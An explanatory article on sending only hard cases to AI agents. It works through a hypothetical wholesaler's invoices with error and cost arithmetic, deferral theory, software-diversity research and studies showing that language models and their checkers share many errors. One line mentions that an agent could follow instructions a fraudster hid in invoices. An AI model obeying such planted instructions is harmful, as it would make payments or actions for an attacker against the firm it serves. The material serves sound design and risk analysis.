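# How sending only the hardest cases to AI agents changes risk

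## What it means to send an AI agent only the hard cases

An AI agent is a computer system that makes decisions or takes actions rather than only answering questions. Most agents run on a large language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. Agents are slower than ordinary software and cost more per decision, so some organisations use ordinary software for most cases and send an agent only the rest.

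A design that sends an AI agent only the hard cases has three parts. The conventional system is a set of rules, a script or a smaller model that handles routine cases. The agent handles the rest. The router is the rule or model that decides whether a case stays with the conventional system or goes to the agent. The cases it sends to the agent are called routed cases. They are not a representative sample, because the router picks them for being unusual or difficult, and most of the questions about the design's safety come from that selection.

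### One invoice on its way through

A hypothetical wholesaler receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month. Its conventional system uses a few dozen matching rules to pay an invoice if it agrees with a purchase order and a delivery note, and reject it if the same invoice has come in before. An invoice arrives for 40 crates of glassware. The order was for 40 crates, the warehouse signed for 40, and the price agrees, so the rules approve the payment without sending the invoice to the agent.

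The next invoice also bills for 40 crates, but the warehouse signed for 38, someone has handwritten a credit on the delivery note, and the supplier has changed its name after a merger. No rule covers this case. The router, which in this firm only checks for missing or conflicting fields, sends the invoice to the agent. The agent reads the correspondence, looks up the merger in the company register and proposes to pay for 38 crates.

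The designer decides what happens next. The payment can go out on the agent's decision alone, or a person in accounts can approve it first. The invoice can also end in a safe stop, a simple and tested response to a case that nobody should decide yet. Here that means holding the payment and telling the supplier it is on hold. If the letter about the merger also gave a new bank account, holding the payment is probably right, because a change of bank details is a familiar sign of fraud.

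The router can make two kinds of mistakes. It can send the agent an invoice that the rules would have settled correctly, which wastes money and risks the agent getting an easy case wrong. It can also leave an invoice with the rules that they will get wrong, in which case the agent's skill makes no difference.

### Rare, hard and out-of-distribution

People tend to say that the agent in these systems gets "the edge cases". The phrase covers three properties, and a case can have any one of them without the others.

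A rare case can be easy. An invoice dated 29 February is rare, but the wholesaler's programmers wrote and tested a rule for leap years that handles it.

A hard case is one that the conventional system is likely to get wrong. It need not be rare or new. Suppose the wholesaler's biggest supplier faxes its delivery notes, and the fax machine smears the totals. These notes come in every day, and the programmers had thousands of them when they tested the software, but it still misreads many of them.

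An out-of-distribution case is unlike the cases a system was trained or tested on, but it need not be rare or hard. Suppose a large supplier switches to a new invoice layout on a Monday. By Friday the wholesaler has hundreds of invoices unlike any in its test files. If the order number and total happen to be where the system's rules look for them, every invoice is still processed correctly, but nobody had reason to expect that on Monday.

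The router needs different detectors for rare cases and hard cases. If it only counts how often each type of case occurs, it will flag the leap-year invoice, which is rare but easy, and miss the smeared faxes, which are common but hard.

Whether a case is hard or out-of-distribution also depends on the system handling it. A letter in Portuguese is out-of-distribution for rules written for English invoices, but a language model has been trained on a lot of Portuguese. Conversely, the rules routinely handle the wholesaler's internal stock codes, which may be meaningless to the agent.

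*SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) offers an example from driving, where accidents blocking a lane and confused traffic around roadworks are scarce in recorded data. A vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, brings common-sense knowledge from web data to such scenes but lacks experience of controlling a vehicle. It can interpret a blocked lane but has not learned to steer around it. The system has one such model reason about the scene and pass detailed instructions to a second model that drives. In a simulator, it beat the best earlier methods by 4.77 points overall and by 8.04 points on eleven kinds of unusual scene. That fits the idea that broad knowledge helps most where driving data are scarce, although better training labels also contributed to the gain. The example illustrates how the two models' knowledge differs, but not the effects of selective calling,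 because the system consults its reasoning model at every step.

Human intuition about difficulty also transfers badly to AI agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compares how long 228 software tasks take people with how difficult they are for 26 AI models. Between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, the difficulty for the models hardly changes. Outside that range, it rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is a much bigger step for a model than going from 3 minutes to 30. A router that sends the agent "anything that would take a clerk more than ten minutes" therefore sets its threshold in a range where, for software tasks at least, human time has little bearing on how difficult a task is for the agent.

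### Declining a case and passing it on

The statistical groundwork for this is selective prediction, which is older than language models. It lets a model decline some cases so that it errs less often on those it answers. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and the error rate on answered cases is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers given.

Suppose the wholesaler's rules get 400 of the 10,000 invoices wrong, or 4%, when they have to decide every one. If they instead decline the 1,000 invoices that fit them worst, coverage falls to 90%. If 90 mistakes remain among the 9,000 answered invoices, the error rate on answered cases is 1%. The other 310 mistakes were among the 1,000 declined invoices, and the risk of error remains there because somebody or something else must now decide them.

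Deferral is the passing of a declined case to another decision-maker, which can also be wrong. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, describe the research on it, "learning to defer", as an extension of selective prediction, which they trace back to work by Chow in 1970. In the standard formulation there are several "experts", any of which may be a program or a person, and each has a fee. The best possible router sends a case $x$ to the expert $j$ with the lowest expected cost:

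$$r^*(x) = \arg\min_j \; \big( \mathbb{E}[\text{loss of expert } j \mid x] + \text{fee}_j \big)$$

Under this formula, the choice depends on how much better the agent does than the rules on a given case, and the case's difficulty for the rules is only a rough guide to that. Suppose a wrong invoice costs the wholesaler £50 on average, the agent costs £2 a call, and the rules cost nothing. On the merged supplier's invoice, the rules might be wrong 30% of the time and the agent 20%. The expected cost is then £15 with the rules and £12 with the agent, including its fee, so the invoice should go to the agent. On a routine invoice, the rules might be wrong 1% of the time and the agent 0.5%. The agent is more accurate there, but its expected cost is £2.25, against 50p for the rules, so the rules should handle it. If both would be wrong 30% of the time, using the agent costs £2 more, however hard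 the invoice is.

The router has to estimate those percentages from past cases, and there may be few similar cases for an unfamiliar invoice.

### The agent in the clerk's chair

Automation has usually meant that machines do the routine work and people handle whatever the machines cannot. In this design, machines still do the routine work, but the exceptions go to an AI agent, much as some scripts now call a model when they fail. People may still be involved later, as reviewers or as a last resort.

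Sending an agent only the exceptions is a bigger change than it looks, because handling them often depends on knowledge that nobody wrote down. An experienced clerk remembers last year's quarrel with the supplier and knows whom to call. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a reference page from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, notes that most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge or long familiarity with a project. METR's test tasks leave all that out, so it compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours. An agent with the same test results as a skilled contractor is therefore in the position of a skilled contractor on the first morning when it receives the wholesaler's strangest invoices. Giving it access to the correspondence helps, but only with what the correspondence covers.

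### Driving planners that consult a slow model

Researchers have built this design for self-driving cars. A car has to revise its path many times a second, and a large language model is too slow to consult each time. "Fast-slow" planners run a small, quick planner at every time step and occasionally call a language model for general guidance, which the quick planner stores and reuses.

It has been an open question when a planner should call the language model. Some planners call it at fixed intervals. Others call it when the scene looks complex, when the quick planner is uncertain about its own path, or when a detector reports an edge case. *ASSCG* (Ang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced these triggers with a small trained model that chooses on each frame whether to query the language model afresh, reuse the stored guidance, or drop the guidance and let the quick planner drive unaided.

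The test used a simulator with a fixed set of scenes and a score that combines collisions, lane discipline, comfort and progress. An existing fast-slow planner that queried its language model on every frame scored 65.00 and took 0.80 seconds per frame. Querying on every fifth frame cut the time to 0.32 seconds and the score to 64.27. The trained gate queried on about 19% of frames, took the same 0.32 seconds and scored 67.28. Better timing therefore raised the score by three points with nearly the same number of calls, and the gate also outscored querying on every frame.

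The reason is that the language model's guidance sometimes made the driving worse. Ang and colleagues call these stretches "failure intervals" and attribute them to misjudged distances, hallucinations about hidden objects and misread local traffic rules. In one straight-road episode, the gate called the model only three times, and the car avoided a collision that occurred when the planner queried the model on every frame. Without the option to drop guidance, the gate's score fell to 66.71. Ang and colleagues also tested fixed schedules on each of 14 types of scene. The best schedule ranged from calling on every frame to calling on one frame in fifty, and for one type it was best never to call.

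Their review of earlier planners also counts against the obvious trigger, scene complexity. One of these planners, VLMPlanner, tested several ways of calling the language model based on how complex the scene was. None scored higher than calling it every time, so complexity evidently did not identify when the model helped.

The result calls for caution because the drives were simulated, the gain was a few points, and the gate was trained to maximise much the same score that the test reported. The language model, LLaMA 2 with 13 billion parameters, was old and small by 2026, and a stronger one might give bad guidance less often. The system would also be too slow for a real road on the hardware used, since 0.32 seconds is about three of the simulator's 0.1-second steps. Still, the result is strong evidence against the idea that an extra opinion from a cleverer model can only help.

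### Why build it, and why worry

The most obvious reason to send an agent only the hard cases is to save time and money. In the driving tests, selective calling cut the average computing time by about 60%, and a wholesaler that sends a tenth of its invoices to an agent pays for a tenth of the calls. The design also reduces risk, because the agent can't misread the 9,000 invoices it never receives, or follow instructions that a fraudster has hidden in them. Routine work also stays easy to audit. An accountant can read the matching rules and run them again on last March's invoices to get the same results, which isn't possible with most agents.

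However, the agent's competence may be least tested on the kinds of cases it is sent. Rare cases provide few examples for testing, out-of-distribution cases by definition provide none for the system in question, and even experts often disagree about the right answer in hard cases. It would be easy to test the agent on thousands of routine invoices, but it won't be sent those.

General measurements of AI ability also have little data on the hardest tasks. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. For the January 2026 version of its tests, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. In March, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence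 interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. An interval that wide suggests that the test had too few tasks hard enough to measure the model's limit.

This is not evidence that the models are bad at long tasks, since by Cotra's account the same model solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially while becoming harder to measure. An agent may therefore be more capable than anyone has been able to show. A builder who assumes that an untested agent will fail may keep sending hard invoices to rules that do worse than the agent would.

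The November update supports the worry too. The rapid gains come on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes weaker results on work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. But Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish. An exception that reaches an agent because no rule fits it will often call for judgment.

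People disagree about how well test results carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios can't be used to judge METR's own tests, because the tasks on the two sides differ and the horizons were extrapolated rather than measured. They are still a reason for caution when using a public chart to estimate an agent's reliability on messy cases.

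Even an accurate average success rate can mislead when a router chooses which cases an agent gets. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent running GPT-5, a model from 2025, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its overall success rate of about half therefore doesn't describe most of the individual tasks. A router picks cases that have something in common, so they may come mostly from the third where the agent always succeeds or mostly from the third where it always fails. The wholesaler could know the agent's exact success rate over all 10,000 invoices and still not know how it will do on the 1,000 the router sends it.

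## Working out what the split does to errors

Suppose the wholesaler now receives 100,000 invoices a year, 95,000 of them routine and 5,000 hard. These figures, like the monthly ones they replace, are invented. The rules get 0.5% of the routine invoices wrong and 40% of the hard ones. The agent gets 15% of the hard invoices wrong, but it also gets 1% of the routine ones wrong because it occasionally misreads a field that the rules always find. A clerk who works through a hard invoice from scratch gets it wrong 8% of the time.

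Suppose also that the router is perfect, so it sends on all the hard invoices and none of the routine ones. Designs that depend on a router would usually do somewhat worse with a real one.

### Four designs compared

The number of errors in a year is then a matter of multiplication:

| Design | Errors on routine invoices | Errors on hard invoices | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules decide everything | 475 | 2,000 | 2,475 |
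| Agent decides everything | 950 | 750 | 1,700 |
| Split: rules decide routine, agent decides hard | 475 | 750 | 1,225 |
| Rules decide routine, clerks decide hard | 475 | 400 | 875 |

The split halves the errors that the rules would make alone. It also makes 475 fewer errors than the agent would if it handled every invoice, but all of that advantage comes from routine invoices, where the rules are more accurate than the agent. If the agent erred on 0.2% of routine invoices instead of 1%, giving it every invoice would produce 940 errors a year, 285 fewer than the split. The firm might still prefer the split because it is cheaper and easier to audit. Models keep improving, so a firm that adopted the split for its accuracy should redo this calculation whenever it changes agents.

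The agent's own record looks far worse under the split. It was wrong on 1.7% of invoices when it decided all of them. Its error rate on routed cases, the invoices it now receives, is 15%. The agent and the invoices haven't changed, but the agent no longer gets the 95,000 easy ones that kept its average down. A manager who watches only the agent's record would see its error rate rise almost ninefold in the same year that the firm's total errors fell. The agent now decides 5% of the invoices and makes 61% of the remaining mistakes.

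If the router sends on a share $r$ of the cases, the error rate of the whole system is

$$e_{\text{total}} = (1-r)\, e_{\text{kept}} + r\, e_{\text{routed}}$$

which here is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 15%, or 1.225%. The firm can measure the rules' error rate on kept invoices from its own records. The agent's error rate on routed invoices is harder to get, and it's tempting to plug in the figure from a general test instead.

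Estimating the split's errors from the agent's overall error rate can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose the agent's vendor truthfully reports an error rate of 1.7% on a representative sample of the wholesaler's invoices. If all of those errors are on routine invoices, the agent makes no mistakes on the hard ones, and the split leaves only the rules' 475 errors. If they are all on hard invoices, the agent gets 34% of them wrong, and the split leaves 2,175 errors, hardly better than using the rules alone.

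### Counting some errors as worse than others

Simply counting errors gives them all equal weight, but errors on hard invoices are likely to be more expensive. Hard invoices involve mergers, disputed credits and changed bank details, and the company may never recover a wrong payment. So let an error on a hard invoice cost 10 units and an error on a routine one cost 1.

The firm can also put every hard invoice into a safe stop. If only errors count, this option always comes out best, because a held invoice is never a wrong one. But a system that held all 100,000 invoices would make no errors and the firm would lose its suppliers. Holding therefore needs a penalty too, set here at 1 unit per invoice to cover the delay, the phone calls and the work of sorting the invoice out later.

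| Design | Weighted cost |
|---|---|
| Rules decide everything | 20,475 |
| Agent decides everything | 8,450 |
| Split: rules decide routine, agent decides hard | 7,975 |
| Rules decide routine, firm holds hard | 5,475 |
| Rules decide routine, clerks decide hard | 4,475 |

Holding the hard invoices is now better than sending them to the agent, even though the agent gets 85% of them right. At a 15% error rate, each hard invoice the agent decides costs 1.5 units on average, while holding it costs 1. The two options break even at a 10% error rate, which is the cost of holding an invoice divided by the cost of getting one wrong. An agent is worth using only if its error rate on hard invoices is below that ratio, even if it is much more accurate than the rules.

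The ranking depends heavily on the weights, so a firm that measures its error rates carefully should probably choose the weights carefully too. If holding an invoice cost 2 units, because suppliers stopped delivering until they were paid, the total for holding would be 10,475, which is higher than the agent's. The figure for clerks leaves out their wages. If a clerk's time costs 0.2 units per invoice, the totals for clerks and holding are equal, and at 0.7 units clerks cost as much as the agent.

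The firm can also divide the 5,000 hard invoices into groups and handle each differently. Suppose 150 of the agent's 750 errors fall in a group of 3,000 invoices, an error rate of 5%, and the other 600 fall in the remaining 2,000, a rate of 30%. Letting the agent decide the first group and holding the second would cost 3,975 in all, less than any design in the table. But the firm would need a way to tell the two groups apart before anyone knows the right answers.

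Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a general version of this accounting. They define the expected cost of a request as the cost of running the models, retrying and reviewing, plus the probability of each kind of failure times the loss it causes. They subtract this cost from the value of the work done, instead of dividing one by the other. In one example, a correct completion is worth a dollar, and they compare a system that completes 20% of requests at a cost of one cent per request with one that completes 90% at ten cents per request. The first produces more value per dollar spent ($20 against $9), but the second produces more net value per request (80 cents against 19). A system that holds most of its cases could therefore score well on a ratio because it does very little at very low cost.

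Abbas and colleagues also leave some harms out of the cost calculation. When nobody can defend a price for a harm, such as a severe medical error or a leak of sensitive personal data, they set a maximum probability for it and reject any design that exceeds that limit, whatever it saves elsewhere. The wholesaler might treat large payments to fraudsters this way. If one in a hundred of the agent's errors on hard invoices were such a payment, the firm would make seven or eight a year. If it could survive only two, it would have to block those payments by some other means before comparing costs.

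### Why a second system fails where the first does

The 15% was an assumption, but there is a good theoretical reason to expect an agent's error rate on routed cases to be well above its average. It comes from software engineering. From the late 1970s, some engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the programs run side by side, and the majority answer is used. If the programs failed independently, two programs that each fail on one in a thousand inputs would fail together on only one in a million.

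Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, use the example of a flight control system to explain the flaw. Landing in turbulent wind shear is harder to program for than level flight in calm air. If one of two programs fails on an input you know nothing else about, that input was probably a difficult one, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too. This is true even if the teams that wrote the programs never met and, on any particular input, one program's failure doesn't change the other's chance of failing.

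Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, turned this idea into a theorem. Imagine all the programs that teams might write for a job, and let $t(x)$ be the share of them that would fail on input $x$. Pick two programs at random. On a given input they fail independently, so the chance that both fail is $t(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

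$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[t^2] = E[t]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(t)$$

The first term, $E[t]^2$, is the answer that independence would give. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which can't be negative. Dividing by the chance that the first program fails, $E[t]$, gives the chance that the second fails given that the first has:

$$P(\text{second fails} \mid \text{first fails}) = E[t] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(t)}{E[t]}$$

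Eckhardt and Lee prove that the two programs fail independently if and only if the variance is zero, which means that every input is equally difficult, apart from inputs that never come up.

The wholesaler's rules show how big the effect can be. Suppose the firm hires a second team to write a new set of rules without speaking to the first team, and any set written this way has a 0.5% chance of failing on a routine invoice and a 40% chance on a hard one. Then $E[t]$ is 2.475%, the variance is about 0.0074, and the formula gives 32%. The second set would be wrong on about 2.5% of all invoices, but on 32% of those the first set gets wrong.

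Counting invoices gives the same answer. The first set fails on 2,475 invoices, of which 2,000 are hard and 475 are routine. The second set fails on 40% of those hard invoices, or 800, and 0.5% of those routine ones, or about 2. That makes about 802 invoices that both sets get wrong, compared with 61 if their failures were independent.

The result is an average over all the pairs of programs that teams might have written, so a particular pair can do better or worse. It also assumes that both programs come from the same population, written by the same kind of programmers using the same methods, which is clearly not true of an AI agent and a set of matching rules.

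### Systems built by different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theorem to this situation. Let $t_A(x)$ be the chance that a program built by method A fails on an input, and $t_B(x)$ the chance for method B. The chance that both fail is then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[t_A]\,E[t_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(t_A, t_B)$$

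The covariance replaces the variance. It is large if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs, zero if their difficulties are unrelated, and negative if each is strong where the other is weak. In the last case, the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The same count as before works for the rules and the agent. Of the 2,475 invoices that the rules get wrong, the agent would get 15% of the 2,000 hard ones wrong and 1% of the 475 routine ones, which comes to about 305, or 12%. That is much lower than the 32% for a second set of rules. It is still about seven times the agent's average of 1.7%. (This assumes that, within each group, the agent is no more likely to fail on the invoices that defeat the rules than on the others, which is probably optimistic.)

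An agent could have a negative covariance. Suppose it is wrong on 1% of hard invoices but on 1.74% of routine ones, because it makes mistakes with the firm's internal stock codes. Its average error rate is still 1.7%, but it fails on only 1.1% of the invoices that the rules get wrong, and the split leaves 525 errors instead of 1,225.

It is unclear whether anyone can count on finding such an agent. In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this research, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) considered negative covariance possible but saw no way to justify assuming it in a real application. Of two sets of experimental data, one showed a positive correlation and the other a negative one, and they describe the negative one as rather contrived. They also warn that a second system that is very different but much less reliable can leave more shared failures than a second system of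 the original kind.

Still, the result is encouraging for this design. Handwritten rules and a model trained on text work very differently, so they probably struggle with different things. The firm has to use its own hard cases to measure how much their errors differ.

The number of shared failures doesn't affect the total for the split. The agent makes 750 errors on the hard invoices, and the total is 1,225 whether the rules would have failed on all 750 or none of them. The overlap matters if the firm uses one system to check the other, running both on every hard invoice, accepting the answer if they agree and holding the invoice if they don't. The following figures assume that when both systems are wrong, they give the same wrong answer. With no shared failures, every error would show up as a disagreement, and the weighted cost of the whole system would be 3,225. With 300 shared failures,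 it would be 5,625, slightly more than holding all the hard invoices. If all 750 of the agent's errors were shared, it would be 9,225, which is worse than using the agent without any check.

### The Knight-Leveson experiment

The theory would matter less if separately written programs failed independently anyway. Knight and Leveson tested this in the mid-1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. The programs had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, a task originally from an aerospace company. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests before it entered the experiment, so that a common set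 wouldn't filter out shared faults.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson also asked the programmers which parts of the problem had been hardest and got surprisingly similar answers, as the idea of difficult inputs would predict.

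Littlewood and colleagues report that majority votes among three of the experiment's programs were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, so the results don't support the common claim that the experiment proves writing several versions is pointless. Reliability varied a lot, however, and some of the three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. Proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and its designers, Knight and Leveson, responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Later experiments also found dependent failures, and also found that several versions were more reliable than one on average. Most of the experiments with enough programs for proper statistics used students and small problems, so their exact figures shouldn't be applied to commercial software.

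One experiment in the same review is closer to the wholesaler's design. Anderson and colleagues (1985) had professional programmers build a "recovery block", in which one program runs first, a test checks its output, and a second program takes over if the output fails. This caught about 70% of the failures the first program would have had on its own. That is a large gain for a fallback, but nearly a third of the failures still got through.

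Interest in the method faded outside safety-critical industries because every extra version cost about as much as the first. That interest is reviving now that language models write code cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But if one model writes all the versions, they come from a single population in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, which is the least favourable case.

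### Shared failures among language models

Many systems use a small language model as the conventional system and a larger one as the agent. They may also add a third model to check the agent. The small and large models are built with similar training data and methods, so theory suggests they will share many failures.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, each with more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the Helm leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, the rates were 42% and 12.7%. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even those from different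 companies with different architectures.

Random choice is a weak baseline because the wrong options in a good test are meant to be tempting, so people would probably also pick the same wrong answer more often than chance. The study measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. This matters when a firm compares two models' answers to catch mistakes, because the comparison misses any error the models share. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used to grade weaker models overstates their accuracy, because it marks the errors it shares with them as correct. A firm that uses another model to measure its agent's error rate on routed cases could therefore get a rate that is too low.

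Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often language models all fail on the same question. The study ran 67 models from 21 providers, current as of June 2026, on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the 330 questions that every model had attempted, or 5.2%. A system whose final answer is always one of the models' answers, such as a router, vote or cascade (a chain that passes a case to a stronger model when the weaker one is unsure), therefore can't be right on more than 94.8% of those questions.

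Chen also used the correlations between pairs of models to calculate how many such questions to expect, and got about 2.3%, less than half the observed rate. Pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models answer four questions, each gets two wrong, and any two of them have exactly one wrong question in common. If that question is the same for every pair, all three models get it wrong. If it is different for each pair, there is no question that all three get wrong. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases.

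The 5.2% rests on only 17 questions, and its 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Mistakes in the answer key would also make every model look wrong, so a few of them could account for part of the gap. Chen found similar or higher rates elsewhere, with 7.9% on programming tasks graded by running the code and 12.7% on graduate-level science questions in free-response form. When the same science questions were multiple choice, questions that defeated every model were much less of a problem, presumably because at least one of the dozens of models guessed right. Few business cases offer a fixed set of options, so the multiple-choice result probably applies less to them.

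With only two systems, as in the wholesaler's split, the pairwise figure is enough to work out the ceiling. The rules and the agent are both wrong on about 305 invoices a year, so no router that picks one of their two answers can get the total below that. The split leaves 1,225 errors because even its perfect router only separates hard invoices from routine ones. Getting down to 305 would take a router that picked the correct answer whenever either system had it. The ceiling doesn't apply to clerks and safe stops, because they aren't limited to those two answers.

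Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested a pairing that resembles cheap conventional software backed by an agent. The cheap part was a "decision model", a classifier that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The expensive part was a large language model that cost 16 to 357 times as much. Both judged whether essays, chatbot replies and other texts met given criteria, in about 5,000 cases that humans had also rated.

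The two designs mostly made the same mistakes, despite being so different. On the errors that one decision model, Jev, made with the most confidence, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For a second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Passing uncertain judgments to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when Rao and Callison-Burch set the thresholds with hindsight.

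Some of this overlap may reflect a shared, stricter standard rather than error, because Jev and the language models all gave lower marks than the human raters on most of the graded scales. An organisation that wants its raters' standard applied would still count these as errors. The 96.0% figure covers confident errors, which a router based on confidence would leave with the first system, so an agent spot-checking those decisions would have approved nearly all the wrong ones.

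### A routing test with two models

*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests almost exactly this split on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. A small model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, answered every question first. If its uncertainty was below a threshold, its answer stood. Otherwise the question went to a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family.

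The router sent 32.77% of the questions to the larger model. The small model was wrong on 8.03% of the answers it kept, and the whole system was wrong on 16.10%. Wang and colleagues don't give the error rate on routed questions, but the formula for the total implies it:

$$e_{\text{routed}} = \frac{16.10\% - 0.6723 \times 8.03\%}{0.3277} \approx 33\%$$

When the larger model answers all the questions, it gets 16.0% wrong, so its error rate doubles on the questions the router sends it. This is the same effect as the wholesaler's jump from 1.7% to 15%, but milder, because the router sends on a third of the cases instead of a twentieth and the two groups differ less in difficulty.

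The published figures also allow a rough comparison of the two models on each group. The small model would have been wrong on about 43% of the routed questions, so passing them on helped. The larger model would have been wrong on about 8% of the questions the small model kept, no better than the small model itself. The system as a whole therefore made almost exactly as many errors as the larger model would have made alone, while calling it on only a third of the questions. The wholesaler's split makes fewer errors than its agent would alone only because the rules beat the agent on routine invoices, and the small model had no such advantage here.

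The paper is mainly about a statistical guarantee. Wang and colleagues choose the threshold so that, under certain conditions, the expected error rate among the kept answers stays below a target, which was 20% in this test. They state plainly that the guarantee doesn't cover the larger model's answers to the routed questions or the system as a whole. A buyer told only that the system had a guaranteed error rate could easily miss this limit. About two thirds of the system's errors were on the routed questions.

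## Choosing which cases to send

The perfect router in the previous calculation separated hard invoices from routine ones, and the agent still made 750 errors on the hard ones. If those errors are spread evenly, about 450 are on invoices that the rules would have settled correctly. A router that sorts invoices only by how hard they are for the rules can't prevent these errors, because it has no information about the agent.

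### Chow's rule

The classic rule for declining a case comes from Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and declining costs $c$. If a system has a chance $p(x)$ of being wrong on case $x$, answering costs $p(x)$ on average and declining costs $c$ for certain. The system should therefore decline when

$$p(x) > c$$

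If $c$, the penalty for declining, is 0.2, the system answers only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. It doesn't need precise probabilities. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that 88% and 96% lead to the same decision, so it is enough to determine whether a case is above or below the threshold. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) note in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of the field, that the penalty for declining has to lie between the penalties for a right and a wrong answer. If it were as high as the penalty for an error, the system would never have a reason to decline.

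The earlier break-even point between the agent and a safe stop, a 10% chance of error, was an application of Chow's rule.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and declined cases when the probability estimates are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The wholesaler could similarly set one threshold for credit notes and another for ordinary invoices.

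Chow's rule works well for a safe stop, because holding one invoice costs about as much as holding another. It works less well for passing invoices to an agent, because the fixed cost $c$ is the same whether the agent will get the invoice right or wrong. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes Chow's rule as the special case in which the second system is always right.

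### When the recipient can be wrong too

Let $q_{\text{rules}}(x)$ and $q_{\text{agent}}(x)$ be the chances that the rules and the agent are right on invoice $x$, and let $c$ now be the price of a call to the agent, as a fraction of the cost of an error. Keeping the invoice costs $1 - q_{\text{rules}}(x)$ on average and sending it costs $1 - q_{\text{agent}}(x) + c$, so the earlier formula, which picks the lowest expected cost, reduces to sending the invoice when

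$$q_{\text{agent}}(x) - q_{\text{rules}}(x) > c$$

Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that no other way of choosing between the two systems has a lower expected cost. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, had already proved this for a recipient that is free to call, where each case goes to whoever is more likely to be right. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, state the rule in terms of expected losses instead of chances of being right, which is more useful when some errors are worse than others.

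Three hypothetical invoices show how the rule differs from sending whatever is hard. As in the first example, a wrong invoice costs £50 and a call to the agent costs £2. Holding an invoice again costs a tenth as much as an error, or £5.

The first invoice comes from a bankrupt supplier, and two companies claim the payment. The second is in Portuguese, which the agent can process but the rules can't. The third bills by the pallet instead of the crate, which the rules occasionally mishandle.

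| Invoice | Rules wrong | Agent wrong | Cost if kept | Cost if sent | Cost if held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankrupt supplier | 45% | 43% | £22.50 | £23.50 | £5.00 |
| In Portuguese | 45% | 3% | £22.50 | £3.50 | £5.00 |
| Billed by the pallet | 8% | 1% | £4.00 | £2.50 | £5.00 |

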